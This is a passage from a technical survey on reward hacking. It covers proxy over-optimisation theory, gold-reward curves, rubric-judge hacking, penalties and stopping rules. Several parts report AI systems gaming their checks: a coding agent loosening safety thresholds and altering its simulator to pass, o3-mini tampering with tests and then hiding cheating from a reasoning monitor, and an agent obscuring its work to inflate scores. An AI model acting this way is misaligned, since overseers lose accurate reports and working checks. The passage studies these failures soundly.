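The error is in how the proof uses a theorem by Samuel Karlin. Roughly, by Karlin's theorem, if a family of distributions shifts steadily towards higher x as θ increases, the average of a fixed function g(x) changes sign no more often as θ varies than g does as x varies. Khalaf and colleagues apply the theorem to the product T × ψ, which changes sign only once for any θ. But ψ depends on θ, so the product isn't a fixed function and the theorem doesn't apply.

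The assumption that true reward is non-negative is another reason for suspicion. The proof relies on it to ensure that T × ψ changes sign only once. But adding a constant makes any bounded reward non-negative without changing where its average rises or falls, so the assumption can't affect the number of peaks.

Khalaf and colleagues also make the claim in their slides for the NeurIPS conference. There they require the method to be "greedy", meaning that a higher θ makes it more likely to choose a response with a higher proxy reward. Both counterexamples satisfy this condition.

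### A condition that restores the single peak

Adding a condition on the true reward repairs the result. If m, the average true reward at each proxy score, rises to one peak and then falls, then expected true reward has at most one peak and no valley as we increase the tilt of the policy or the n in best-of-n.

For any level c, the fixed function m − c changes sign at most twice, from negative to positive and back. Karlin's theorem holds for any number of sign changes under tilting and best-of-n, so applying it to m − c shows that expected true reward also crosses c at most twice, in the same order. A curve with two peaks would cross some level at least three times, so expected true reward has at most one peak. The monotone likelihood ratio property alone guarantees the theorem only for functions that change sign once, so other selection methods need a stronger condition.

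For best-of-n there is also a direct proof. Integrating by parts gives the slope of expected true reward as

∫ m′(u) uⁿ ln(1/u) du.

Suppose m peaks at u₀. Dividing the slope by u₀ⁿ doesn't change its sign, and gives each contribution a factor of (u/u₀)ⁿ. As n increases, this factor shrinks for u below u₀, where the contributions are positive, and grows for u above u₀, where they are negative. The total therefore falls as n increases, so the slope can change sign at most once, from positive to negative.

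The three-response example satisfies the condition, so 1.13 is its only peak. The true reward with bands rises twice, so it does not satisfy the condition. The condition applies to each prompt separately. If the true reward peaks at n = 3 on some prompts and n = 300 on others, the average over all prompts can have two peaks.

Identifying the regime takes care even when the true reward has a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues infer the initial direction from the slope of the true reward at the lowest proxy percentile, and the final direction from its slope at the highest. Suppose the true reward is 1 + u − 2u², where u is the proxy percentile as a fraction, so that it rises until the 25th percentile and then falls. Their test predicts reward hacking, in which the expected true reward rises before it falls. But the expected true reward declines from the start, from 0.83 at n = 1 to 0.67 at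 n = 2 and 0.47 at n = 4. Every percentile counts equally at n = 1, so the correct test of the initial direction is the sign of the covariance between the true reward and ln u across all percentiles.

### Finding the threshold with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues also provide an algorithm, HedgeTune, to locate the *hacking threshold*, the pressure beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward still rises. It takes a set of responses with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and searches for the value of θ at which the estimated slope of true reward is zero. For best-of-n it solves

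∫ T(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The analyst needs true scores only for this calibration, so they can come from an evaluator that is too expensive to use on every response.

In their illustrative example, the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which peaks near the 92nd percentile. By their formula, best-of-n raises the expected true reward from 0.19 at n = 1 to 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, then lowers it to 0.32 at n = 80. HedgeTune finds this peak correctly because the single-peak condition holds.

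On the banded example, the same search could fail. The slope is positive at both n = 1 and n = 500, so a bisection between them would find no change of sign. A search that starts near n = 25 could converge to the valley. Since the paired scores are already available, plotting the whole estimated curve takes almost no extra computation and avoids both mistakes.

HedgeTune also tunes *soft best-of-n*, which draws n responses and then picks one with probability proportional to e^(λu). According to the paper's main text, the best λ makes the covariance between true reward and u zero over all selected responses. The appendix derives a different condition, that the covariance within each set of n draws, averaged over sets, is zero. The appendix is right, because λ affects only the choice within a set. With n = 1 there is no choice, so the slope of true reward with respect to λ is zero for every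 λ, even if the overall covariance is large.

Their third method, *Best-of-Poisson*, makes n random by adding one to a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. Varying μ gives continuous control over the pressure. When Best-of-Poisson and the tilted policy have the same expected proxy percentile, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 higher. This bound applies to a policy tilted by percentiles, which can behave very differently from one tilted by raw rewards when a few responses have extreme scores.

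Khalaf and colleagues tested the methods in two settings. In the first, a small language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. The proxy matched the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. From n ≈ 50 onwards, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, even when the reversal affected only the top 5%. This setting has a single reversal built in, so it doesn't test whether real rewards have only one.

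The second setting used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts and small proxy models trained on the preferences of a stronger reward model. In some runs true reward rose and then fell, and limiting n or λ preserved the gain. In other runs the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, and the best choice was the reference policy. The NeurIPS slides add results on two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU Pro and GPQA, where tuning also helped, even with proxy models of 8 billion parameters.

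### Errors with heavy tails

The path of tilted policies does not exist if very high proxy rewards are too common under the reference policy. Z, the reference policy's average of e^(βR), is then infinite for every positive β. Such a reward distribution is called *heavy-tailed*. As Khalaf and colleagues note, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a KL penalty does not prevent reward hacking when the error in the proxy is heavy-tailed.

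Suppose the chance that a reference response has a proxy reward above t is 1/t³ for t above 1. The proxy reward then has finite variance, so its initial covariance with any bounded true reward is well defined. A policy could copy the reference policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise draw from the reference responses with proxy rewards above one million. Its expected proxy reward would be about 1,500, and its KL divergence from the reference policy would be at most 0.001 × ln(10¹⁸), or about 0.04. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, its expected true reward would differ from the reference policy's by at most 0.001.

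Choosing responses further into the tail, but less often, can make the proxy reward as high as we like and the KL divergence as small as we like. With a standard normal proxy reward, a KL divergence of 0.04 allows a gain of at most 0.29. The KL divergence needed to reach a proxy reward of t grows like t² under a normal tail, but only like log t under this heavier one.

Heavy tails also affect m. If the proxy is the true reward plus an independent heavy-tailed error, and the true reward is bounded, then an extremely high score is almost always due to the error. The average true reward at such scores returns to the reference policy's average. Strong optimisation therefore loses whatever weak optimisation gained, but need not do worse than the reference policy.

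Real reward models give finite scores to a finite number of possible responses, so their tilted policies always exist. A long tail still makes the initial slope nearly useless. If we cap the rewards in the example at one million, the capped responses start with a total probability of only 10⁻¹⁸, but they hold most of the tilted policy's probability once β passes about 0.00004.

### How large the loss can become

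In the three-response example, true reward can't fall below −5, the reward of the worst response. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when optimising an incomplete proxy leads to unlimited loss. In their model, the designer's true utility increases with each of L attributes of the world, and a resource constraint limits which combinations are possible. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and an agent changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

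Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. This extends the neglect of unmeasured dimensions in Wang and Huang's model to any increasing proxy, but does not show that the neglect is harmful.

The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss. For every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be closed and bounded. In other words, gains in other attributes cannot make up for one attribute getting worse without limit. When the condition holds, the agent drives utility below any chosen level if the neglected attributes can fall far enough. Otherwise, there is some incomplete proxy and some path of optimisation for which the loss is not unlimited.

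Suppose there are two attributes, a and b, with true utility a + b and a proxy equal to a. If the resource constraint is eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 2, the condition holds. Starting from a = −1 and b = 0.49, with all resources in use, utility is −0.51, and a small increase in a lowers b by only 0.23 times as much. Utility therefore rises at first, reaching 0 at a = b = 0. After that, a can rise by at most another 0.69, while b can fall without limit. If b can't go below −10, utility ends at about −9.3. Under the constraint a + b ≤ 0, by contrast, an agent that always uses all its resources keeps utility at exactly 0 however far it increases a, because each unit increase in a lowers b by one unit.

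Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the pattern with a content recommender that optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality but ignores diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. In their simulation, utility first rises and then falls below its starting value, whichever two attributes the proxy includes. The loss is limited, though, because pushing the neglected attributes below 0 would increase their squares and use up part of the 100. The best division gives each attribute 5, for a utility of 20. Complete optimisation of two attributes gives them about 7.1 each and leaves the others at 0, for a utility of 14.1.

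*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) adds an estimate of how much a designer must communicate to prevent such a collapse. It assumes that rewards depend only on outcomes and that the agent knows its environment and fully maximises the proxy. In its example, a coding agent manages a power grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes.

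They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold V. This threshold lies between the value of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes and the much lower value of competently maximising an arbitrary reward. To stay above V, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × KL(V ‖ ε)

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome. The KL term compares two coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε, where ε is slightly above the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary reward. The factor 1/p appears because most specified outcomes are out of reach in any given environment, so the proxy has to rank many alternatives correctly.

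Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of them. The formula gives much smaller numbers, even without optimistic assumptions. With V = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The KL term depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. It would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were rarer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion.

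The bound also assumes that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. A second version sorts outcomes into known groups, with equal rewards within each group, and redefines p as the chance of reaching a given group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance may stay small. But if the groups are broad enough that a capable agent can nearly always reach any one of them, the factor of a million disappears and the same calculation gives about 4 bits.

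Their other result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns low pressure. They start from a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies and tilt it towards a proxy. If those policies sometimes differ in true value, some proxy and some positive pressure produce more true reward than the starting point, however few bits the proxy is allowed to contain.

The covariance formula explains why this requires so little information. Suppose there are finitely many possible true rewards, and the proxy equals the true one with a small probability and is otherwise constant. The proxy contains very little information on average, but its expected covariance with the true reward is positive, so a small enough pressure helps. The law guarantees only that some such proxy exists, not that a particular designer's proxy has a positive initial slope. It also gives no estimate of the pressure at which the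 gain ends.

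## How far true reward follows the initial slope in experiments

The initial covariance between the proxy and the true reward does not show how long true reward will keep rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how long it rises in decision problems small enough to solve exactly. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

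### Drops in small decision problems

Karwowski and colleagues used grids with two exits, grids with a cliff along one edge, trees, and problems with random transitions between states. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They applied optimisation pressure in two ways. One method adds a bonus for randomness to the reward and gradually shrinks the bonus. The other gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value times a pressure parameter. At zero pressure, the agent chooses actions uniformly at random under both methods.

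The experiment produced 30,400 data points, each covering one proxy under one method as the pressure increased. True reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of them. Most proxies contained some of the true reward by construction, so this figure does not estimate how often a learned reward model would fail.

The researchers measure how far a proxy is from the true reward by treating each reward as a list of numbers, one for every action in every state. They keep only the part of each list that can affect how policies rank, then take the angle between those parts. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. Proxies at wider angles tended to produce larger drops and earlier peaks, but the correlation between the angle and the size of the drop was only 0.29, so the angle is a weak predictor for any single case.

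### Why the path turns

Expected reward is linear in the visit counts, so each reward has a fixed direction of steepest increase. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90° and the starting policy uses every action, steepest ascent on the proxy raises the true reward at a constant rate. This continues until the path reaches the boundary of feasible behaviour, where the policy has stopped taking at least one action. Further gains on the proxy then have to come from other changes, which may lower the true reward.

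Suppose two numbers, u and v, describe the visit counts. The proxy is v, the true reward is v − u, and the policy can't go above the line v = 1 + u/2 or past u = 4.

| Position (u, v) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 3 | −1 |

The path goes straight up from (0, 0), and each unit of proxy reward brings one unit of true reward. At (0, 1) it meets the boundary and turns right. An analyst could measure both slopes perfectly at the start and still not foresee the turn, because it depends on the boundary's position and tilt.

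The two rewards here are 45° apart, and the proxy is about 27° from the perpendicular to the boundary. True reward can fall along a boundary only if the angle between the rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular. If the true reward were v − u/4, the rewards would be 14° apart, and true reward would keep rising to 2 at the corner.

In problems with many states, the path meets one boundary after another. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. Later segments therefore run closer to perpendicular to the proxy, which makes a fall in true reward more likely. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this path. That is less certain for a policy defined by logits, because ordinary gradient ascent also multiplies each change by the action's current probability.

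### Stopping before the turn

The same geometry gives a stopping rule. Let θ be an upper bound on the angle between the rewards. Training should stop before the first step for which

(proxy gain) / (distance moved in the visit counts) < sin θ × (length of the projected proxy).

A step would lower at least one possible true reward within θ of the proxy if and only if it satisfies this inequality. In the example, the proxy gain per unit of distance falls from 1 to 0.45 at the boundary. This is below the threshold of 0.71 for θ = 45°, so training stops at (0, 1), the peak. The loop condition in the paper's printed pseudocode is reversed, so implementations should use the inequality instead.

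If θ is an upper bound, true reward never falls before the stopping point. If the proxy gain per unit of distance also keeps decreasing, no other point on the path has a higher worst-case true reward. In experiments with the same environments and rewards as before, the stopping rule prevented every drop in true reward.

Stopping early can lose true reward. If the true reward in the example were v − u/4 but the analyst knew only that θ was at most 45°, training would stop at a true reward of 1 instead of 2. Across the experiments, the average loss was about 10% in the random problems, 20% in trees, 30% in plain grids and 44% in grids with cliffs. In a regression on the runs that had a drop, stopping early broke even at a drop of about 21% of the full range of true reward. For smaller drops, it lost more true reward on average than it saved.

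The rule also requires knowing θ in advance, and θ cannot be computed from labels on the reference policy's responses alone. For a single choice, cos θ is the correlation between the two rewards when every response is equally likely. In the coding example with broken programs, working programs and tampering, the correlation among the reference policy's responses is +0.88, but cos θ is −0.88 because θ gives tampering as much weight as the common responses. That makes θ 152°, so no first step is safe. The simulations avoided this mismatch because they started from a uniformly random policy, whereas a language model starts from a policy that makes most responses extremely rare.

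### Gold-reward curves

For language models, researchers measure true reward at increasing optimisation pressure and fit a curve. This work follows the approach of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the results. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores.

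Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The gains in gold reward fitted

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

with separate values of α and β for each method.

For best-of-n, α is the initial slope of true reward against d. The covariance formula implies that this curve starts out straight, since d at first grows in proportion to the optimisation pressure. For a tilted policy, the initial slope in d is √2 times the correlation between the rewards times the standard deviation of the true reward. An analyst can estimate both the correlation and the standard deviation from the reference policy's responses.

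The second coefficient, β, determines where the gain stops growing. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). Suppose two proxies both have α = 1, but one has β = 0.1 and the other 0.2. At d = 0.5 their gains are 0.475 and 0.45, which would be hard to tell apart with noisy labels, but their maximum gains are 2.5 and 1.25.

In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit proxies of every size with one value of α, so only β varied. At d = 1 the logarithm in their formula is zero, so the fitted gain equals α whatever β is. The fitted curves for the smallest and largest proxies therefore cross there, although their peaks differ. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and the researchers say it probably does not hold near that point. A version with a finite initial slope extrapolated substantially worse.

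*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* bases its choice of best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000, then tests the formula up to n = 60,000. This was a prediction made in advance, but it extended d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, only from about 2.4 to 3.2. The formulas also describe averages over many prompts, and scores on a single prompt can behave differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 picked "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and best-of-30,000 picked one about a pothole, which scored 0.55.

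### Rubrics and judges in current training

Many developers now use another language model as the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true reward T plus a bias B plus noise. If the noise is independent of T, the covariance formula gives the slope of true reward as

Var(T) + Cov(T, B).

True reward can therefore rise even when the judge has a large bias. It falls only when the covariance between bias and true reward T among the current responses is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance of T. Training can cause this by making the responses uniformly good, which shrinks Var(T), or by finding responses that the judge scores highly because they are worse.

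*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracked this process in a 7-billion-parameter model that answered medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, and a verifier model decided which criteria an answer met. A weak verifier agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 76–83% of criteria, and a strong one agreed on 92%. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the verifier had newly credited but all three panel models rejected.

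With the weak verifier, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. The weak verifier's own scores did not show this decline, since they were highest at or near the last checkpoint.

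*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall using a stronger judge as the true reward. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak while the training score kept improving. The paper argues that this must be reward hacking, since a merely biased judge would shift the whole curve by a constant. This argument assumes that the bias is constant. If the stronger judge disliked long answers and training made answers longer, its scores could fall without any loss of quality.

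*Chasing the Tail* (2025) simulated a proxy that was wrong only about the best responses. Performance could look acceptable at small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grew. Such errors can be hidden in a proxy's overall accuracy. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tasks than those that answer directly, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when a policy trains against them.

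Updating the proxy restores the initial slope but does not necessarily extend the range over which true reward follows it. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a proxy to predict an expert model's scores and repeatedly updated it on new responses. Each update made the proxy agree with the expert again, but training over-optimised it within 200 steps every time. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was considerably more robust.

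These experiments used learned judges, and the curves may look different for verifiable rewards, such as exact answers or test suites. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work in which models made substantial gains even when the rewards were spurious, so an early rise in true reward may not come from the information in the proxy. A control run with random rewards would show how much of the initial slope the proxy explains.

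### A correlation that breaks under optimisation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as a case in which the initial slope fails to predict the outcome. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and a policy optimised on that proxy must earn less true reward than the reference policy. In a 2025 talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw described the reference policy as the behaviour that the designer had in mind when writing the reward, or that supplied the data for learning it.

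In the coding example, true reward peaks at a pressure of 1.13 but stays above the reference policy's 0.49 until about 1.83. Karwowski and colleagues would count a drop from 1.13, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues would count reward hacking only from about 1.83.

"Correlated Proxies" tests its definition of reward hacking in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was short commutes. The trained cars stopped on the on-ramp, which let highway traffic move faster but left everyone behind them stuck. The other four environments were a pandemic simulator whose proxy omitted political costs, an insulin controller whose proxy prioritised the cost of insulin, a language model, and a gridworld in which a sprinkler made all the tomatoes look watered. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and optimising the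 proxy without a penalty reduced true reward.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

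Each entry is the median true reward over five runs. Each penalty entry uses the strength that gave the best true reward, so matching these results would require true-reward labels to choose the strength.

The last column shows the method that Laidlaw and colleagues propose. The χ² divergence is the average of (new frequency / old frequency − 1)² over the reference policy's behaviour. A response that becomes 1,000 times as likely adds about 7 times its new frequency to the KL divergence, but about 1,000 times its new frequency to the χ² divergence. Penalising changes in visit counts instead of action probabilities matters in tasks with many steps, where giving slightly less insulin at each step can lead to a very different glucose level. The two penalties are equivalent when a language model gives one response to a prompt.

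If r is the correlation under the reference policy, they prove that

(true gain)/σ_T ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain)/σ_R − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where σ_T and σ_R are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. Maximising the right-hand side means maximising proxy reward minus σ_R√(1 − r²) times the square root of χ².

In the coding example, the policy that results from this penalty writes no broken programs, tampers in 1.1% of its responses and earns a true reward of 0.94, compared with the theorem's guaranteed minimum of 0.82. A tilted policy with the same proxy reward tampers in about 7% of its responses and earns a true reward of only 0.45.

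But the calculation uses the exact correlation, r = 0.88, and the guarantee depends on how accurately r is estimated. A sample of 1,000 reference responses has a 37% chance of containing no tampering. The two rewards would then agree on every response, the estimated correlation would be 1 and the formula would set the penalty to zero. Optimisation would end in constant tampering.

Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. Their objective then prevents reward hacking but can't guarantee any improvement.

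### Calibrating a usable range

An analyst can find a usable range by measuring true reward at several pressures in a trial run. Labels at higher pressure are more informative because optimisation makes the exploit common enough to observe. In the coding example, 100 responses from the reference policy have a 90% chance of containing no tampering. At a pressure of 2, where 8.8% of responses involve tampering, 100 responses have about a 0.01% chance of containing none.

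Estimates of true reward from the labels also need confidence intervals. With 100 labels at that pressure, the estimate would be about 0.36 ± 0.33, which is too imprecise to establish a fall from the peak of 0.67. With 500 labels, the margin would be ± 0.15, which is enough. If the analyst measures ten pressures and the errors are independent, 95% intervals have up to a 40% chance of missing at least one true value. Using 99.5% intervals reduces that chance to about 5%.

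The highest of ten noisy estimates tends to be too high. It is safer to choose the pressure with the highest lower confidence limit, fix it before the main run, and check it during that run with fresh labels. HedgeTune automates the search for a peak, but its output needs the same check. Stopping somewhat early often keeps most of the gain. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, stopping at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence keeps 75% of it.

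Labelling only a few checkpoints keeps the cost down. The stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so the researchers used it only periodically. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper signal, which compares the probabilities the model gives to its answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. In all four main runs, this signal and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. An analyst could use the signal to choose which checkpoints to label.

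The range holds only under the conditions tested. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for similar results, so a KL limit from one method should not be used for the other. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the peak in true reward must also depend on how many comparisons the proxy learned from, so the range should be recalibrated after the reward model is retrained.

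*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows how to estimate the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the reference policy's responses alone. It also proves that the gap between optimising the proxy and optimising the gold reward depends on the KL penalty and the mean squared error between the two rewards. That result assumes that proxies are unbiased on average, so it does not cover the systematic biases that rubric training exploits.

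### What a synthetic gold reward cannot show

A gold reward model is itself a proxy for what people want. Gao and colleagues' curves measure how far errors in the smaller reward model used for training lead a policy away from the gold model, but not how far the gold model is from people's intentions. Gao and colleagues also warn that different reward models may make correlated mistakes. If the gold model shares the training model's entire bias, its score never falls, however bad the responses become. If the two models share only some biases, the gold score can keep rising after quality has started to decline, and an analyst relying on it would set the limit on optimization too high.

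Laidlaw and colleagues did not train their language model on its supposed true reward as a best-case comparison, because they had found that the model could hack that reward too with enough optimisation.

A stronger judge doesn't help if it uses the same flawed rubric. Even with the strong verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. An analyst who calibrated on the panel's rubric scores would have seen no peak. Catching this problem requires some labels at the chosen stopping point from people or judges evaluating the whole response without the rubric.

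## Predicting the response to a changed reward or a more capable model

An analyst checks an optimum for one reward and one model. When developers later patch the reward or train a larger model on it, they would like to predict the new behaviour without starting again. They can use first-order conditions to do this because an interior optimum must keep satisfying them as the reward or model changes.

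### How fast an optimum moves

Let U(x, s) be the objective, where x describes the behaviour and s is something the designers can change, such as the size of a bonus. At an interior optimum the slope in x is zero. If s changes slightly, x has to move just far enough to bring the slope back to zero, so

dx/ds = −U_xs / U_xx.

Here U_xx is the curvature in x, and U_xs is the rate at which the slope in x changes with s. The *implicit function theorem* guarantees a smooth path of stationary points through the current one if the curvature there is not zero. With many parameters, the matrix of second derivatives replaces U_xx.

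The theorem follows one stationary point, which may not remain the best one when the reward changes. On the earlier two-peaked curve, the highest score is at x = 4, where the coding assistant returns the tests' expected answers. Suppose the designers discourage this with a penalty of s per unit of x. The curvature at x = 4 is −72, so the formula predicts that the best x falls to 4 − s/72. At s = 8.8 it predicts 3.88, and the best x is in fact 3.86. At s = 9 it still predicts about 3.88, but the best x is 0.80, because the other peak is higher once the penalty exceeds about 8.89.

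An analyst can therefore forecast a maximiser's response only if the optimum is unique at every value of s between the old value and the new one. A unique optimum moves continuously with s if the objective is continuous and the choices form a closed and bounded set.

Gradient ascent in small steps instead stays on the peak near x = 4 until the penalty reaches about 25.4, where that peak disappears, and then moves to about x = 0.57. If the designers later remove the penalty, x rises only to 1. Under the same reward, the assistant is at x = 4 before the penalty is introduced and at x = 1 after it is removed, so predicting how a trained policy will respond requires knowing its starting point as well as the new reward.

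For a policy trained with a KL penalty, the optimal output probabilities are unique. If the designers add sΔ(y) to the reward of each response y, the tilted policy's average of any quantity q initially changes at the rate β × Cov(q, Δ) as s increases from 0. In the earlier example of the assistant that sometimes tampers with its tests, 8.8% of responses involve tampering at β = 2. For a penalty of 0.1 on tampering, extrapolating at this rate gives 7.2%, close to the exact figure of 7.3%. For a penalty of 1, it gives −7%, which is impossible, and the exact figure is 1.3%.

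### Ties between equally good responses

A test suite gives the same score to every program that passes, so ties are common in the training of language models. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how the best policy depends on the reward when ties occur.

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted reward that follows if every later choice is optimal. If no reward changes by more than ε, no action's value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A small change in reward therefore changes values only slightly, but it can still change the optimal policy abruptly. When two actions tie, Xu raises the value of one by an arbitrarily small amount, then works backwards to a reward function that produces the new values. This reward differs from the old one by at most 1 + γ times that amount, yet a policy that always took the other action must now switch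 to remain optimal. A policy that divides its choices evenly among m tied actions also changes, by a *total variation distance* of (m − 1)/m. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions.

Xu also proves that the best policy changes continuously with the reward if every state has a unique best action under the current reward and all nearby ones. A deterministic policy that chooses from a finite vocabulary cannot change slightly, so a small enough reward change leaves it exactly the same. This is stronger than the "minor, predictable changes in text generation" that Xu infers for a language model. If the best action's value exceeds the next best by at least δ in every state, any reward change smaller than δ(1 − γ)/2 leaves the policy unchanged. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that threshold is 0.0005.

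The jump disappears if training adds randomness through a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. The weight on this bonus is the *temperature* α. With two possible responses, the first has probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/α)), where the gap is its reward minus the other's. The table shows the effect of moving the gap from +0.1 to −0.1.

| Temperature | Probability at +0.1 | Probability at −0.1 | Actual change | Change predicted from the slope at +0.1 |
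|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | −0.9999 | −0.0009 |

Both curves are smooth, so the implicit function theorem applies at every point on them. Even so, the local prediction at the lower temperature is too small by a factor of about 1,100.

Xu proves that, with the entropy bonus, the policy in any state moves by a total variation distance of at most

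ε / (2α(1 − γ)),

where ε is the largest change in any reward. In the two-response case γ is 0 and each reward moves by 0.1. The bound is 0.05 at temperature 1, which is almost exactly the actual change. At temperature 0.01 it is 5, which gives no information because the distance can never exceed 1.

The same inequality applies to a KL penalty if we treat each whole response as a single choice, because the reference policy's contribution cancels. The bound becomes βε/2. At β = 20, it guarantees a distance below 0.1 only if the reward changes by less than 0.01 for every response, including responses the model has never produced. Raising the temperature makes the policy more stable but also makes it choose worse responses more often. At temperature 1, it picks the worse of the two responses almost half the time.

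### Xu's evidence from language models

Most of Xu's empirical evidence comes from reinterpreting other researchers' experiments. In one, OpenAI trained versions of its o3-mini model on coding tasks with a grader that could not detect tampering with the tests, and attempts to cheat rose to nearly 80%. In a follow-up, researchers penalised the model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model solved more tasks honestly, but it also learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. Xu reads the change as a jump between two strategies of nearly equal reward, but acknowledges that the size of the penalty is unknown and that a large penalty could produce a large change in behaviour without any discontinuity.

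Another reward for correct answers subtracts 0.0003 for each token by which the reasoning misses a requested length, and the models trained on it learned to control their length. This penalty is not a small perturbation either, although Xu treats it as a tie-breaker. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, almost a third of the reward for a correct answer.

Xu's own experiment comes closer to a test. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model on prompts about safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each. A second model, trained on the same data with a slightly modified safety reward, performed very differently from the first on safety and values benchmarks. A third, trained with the original rewards but without about 200 ambiguous prompts, also differed from the first. Xu does not report how much the safety reward changed. Xu also describes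 only one trained model per condition, so ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the difference. Comparing two versions of the reward also cannot show whether behaviour changes abruptly or rapidly but continuously between them. Testing this would require training several models on mixtures of the old and new rewards, with repeated runs for each mixture.

### A budget for influencing the score

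A more capable model can reach a tie even if nobody changes the reward. Suppose an agent has a budget B and spends m of it on influencing the score, for example by making its work hard to check. It spends the rest on honest work. Its total score is

√(B − m) + 1.2m²/(1 + m²).

The first term represents honest output. The second grows very slowly at first, as it might if a little obfuscation did not fool anyone, then grows faster and levels off below 1.2.

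| Budget B | Slope at m = 0 | Best m | Honest output | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
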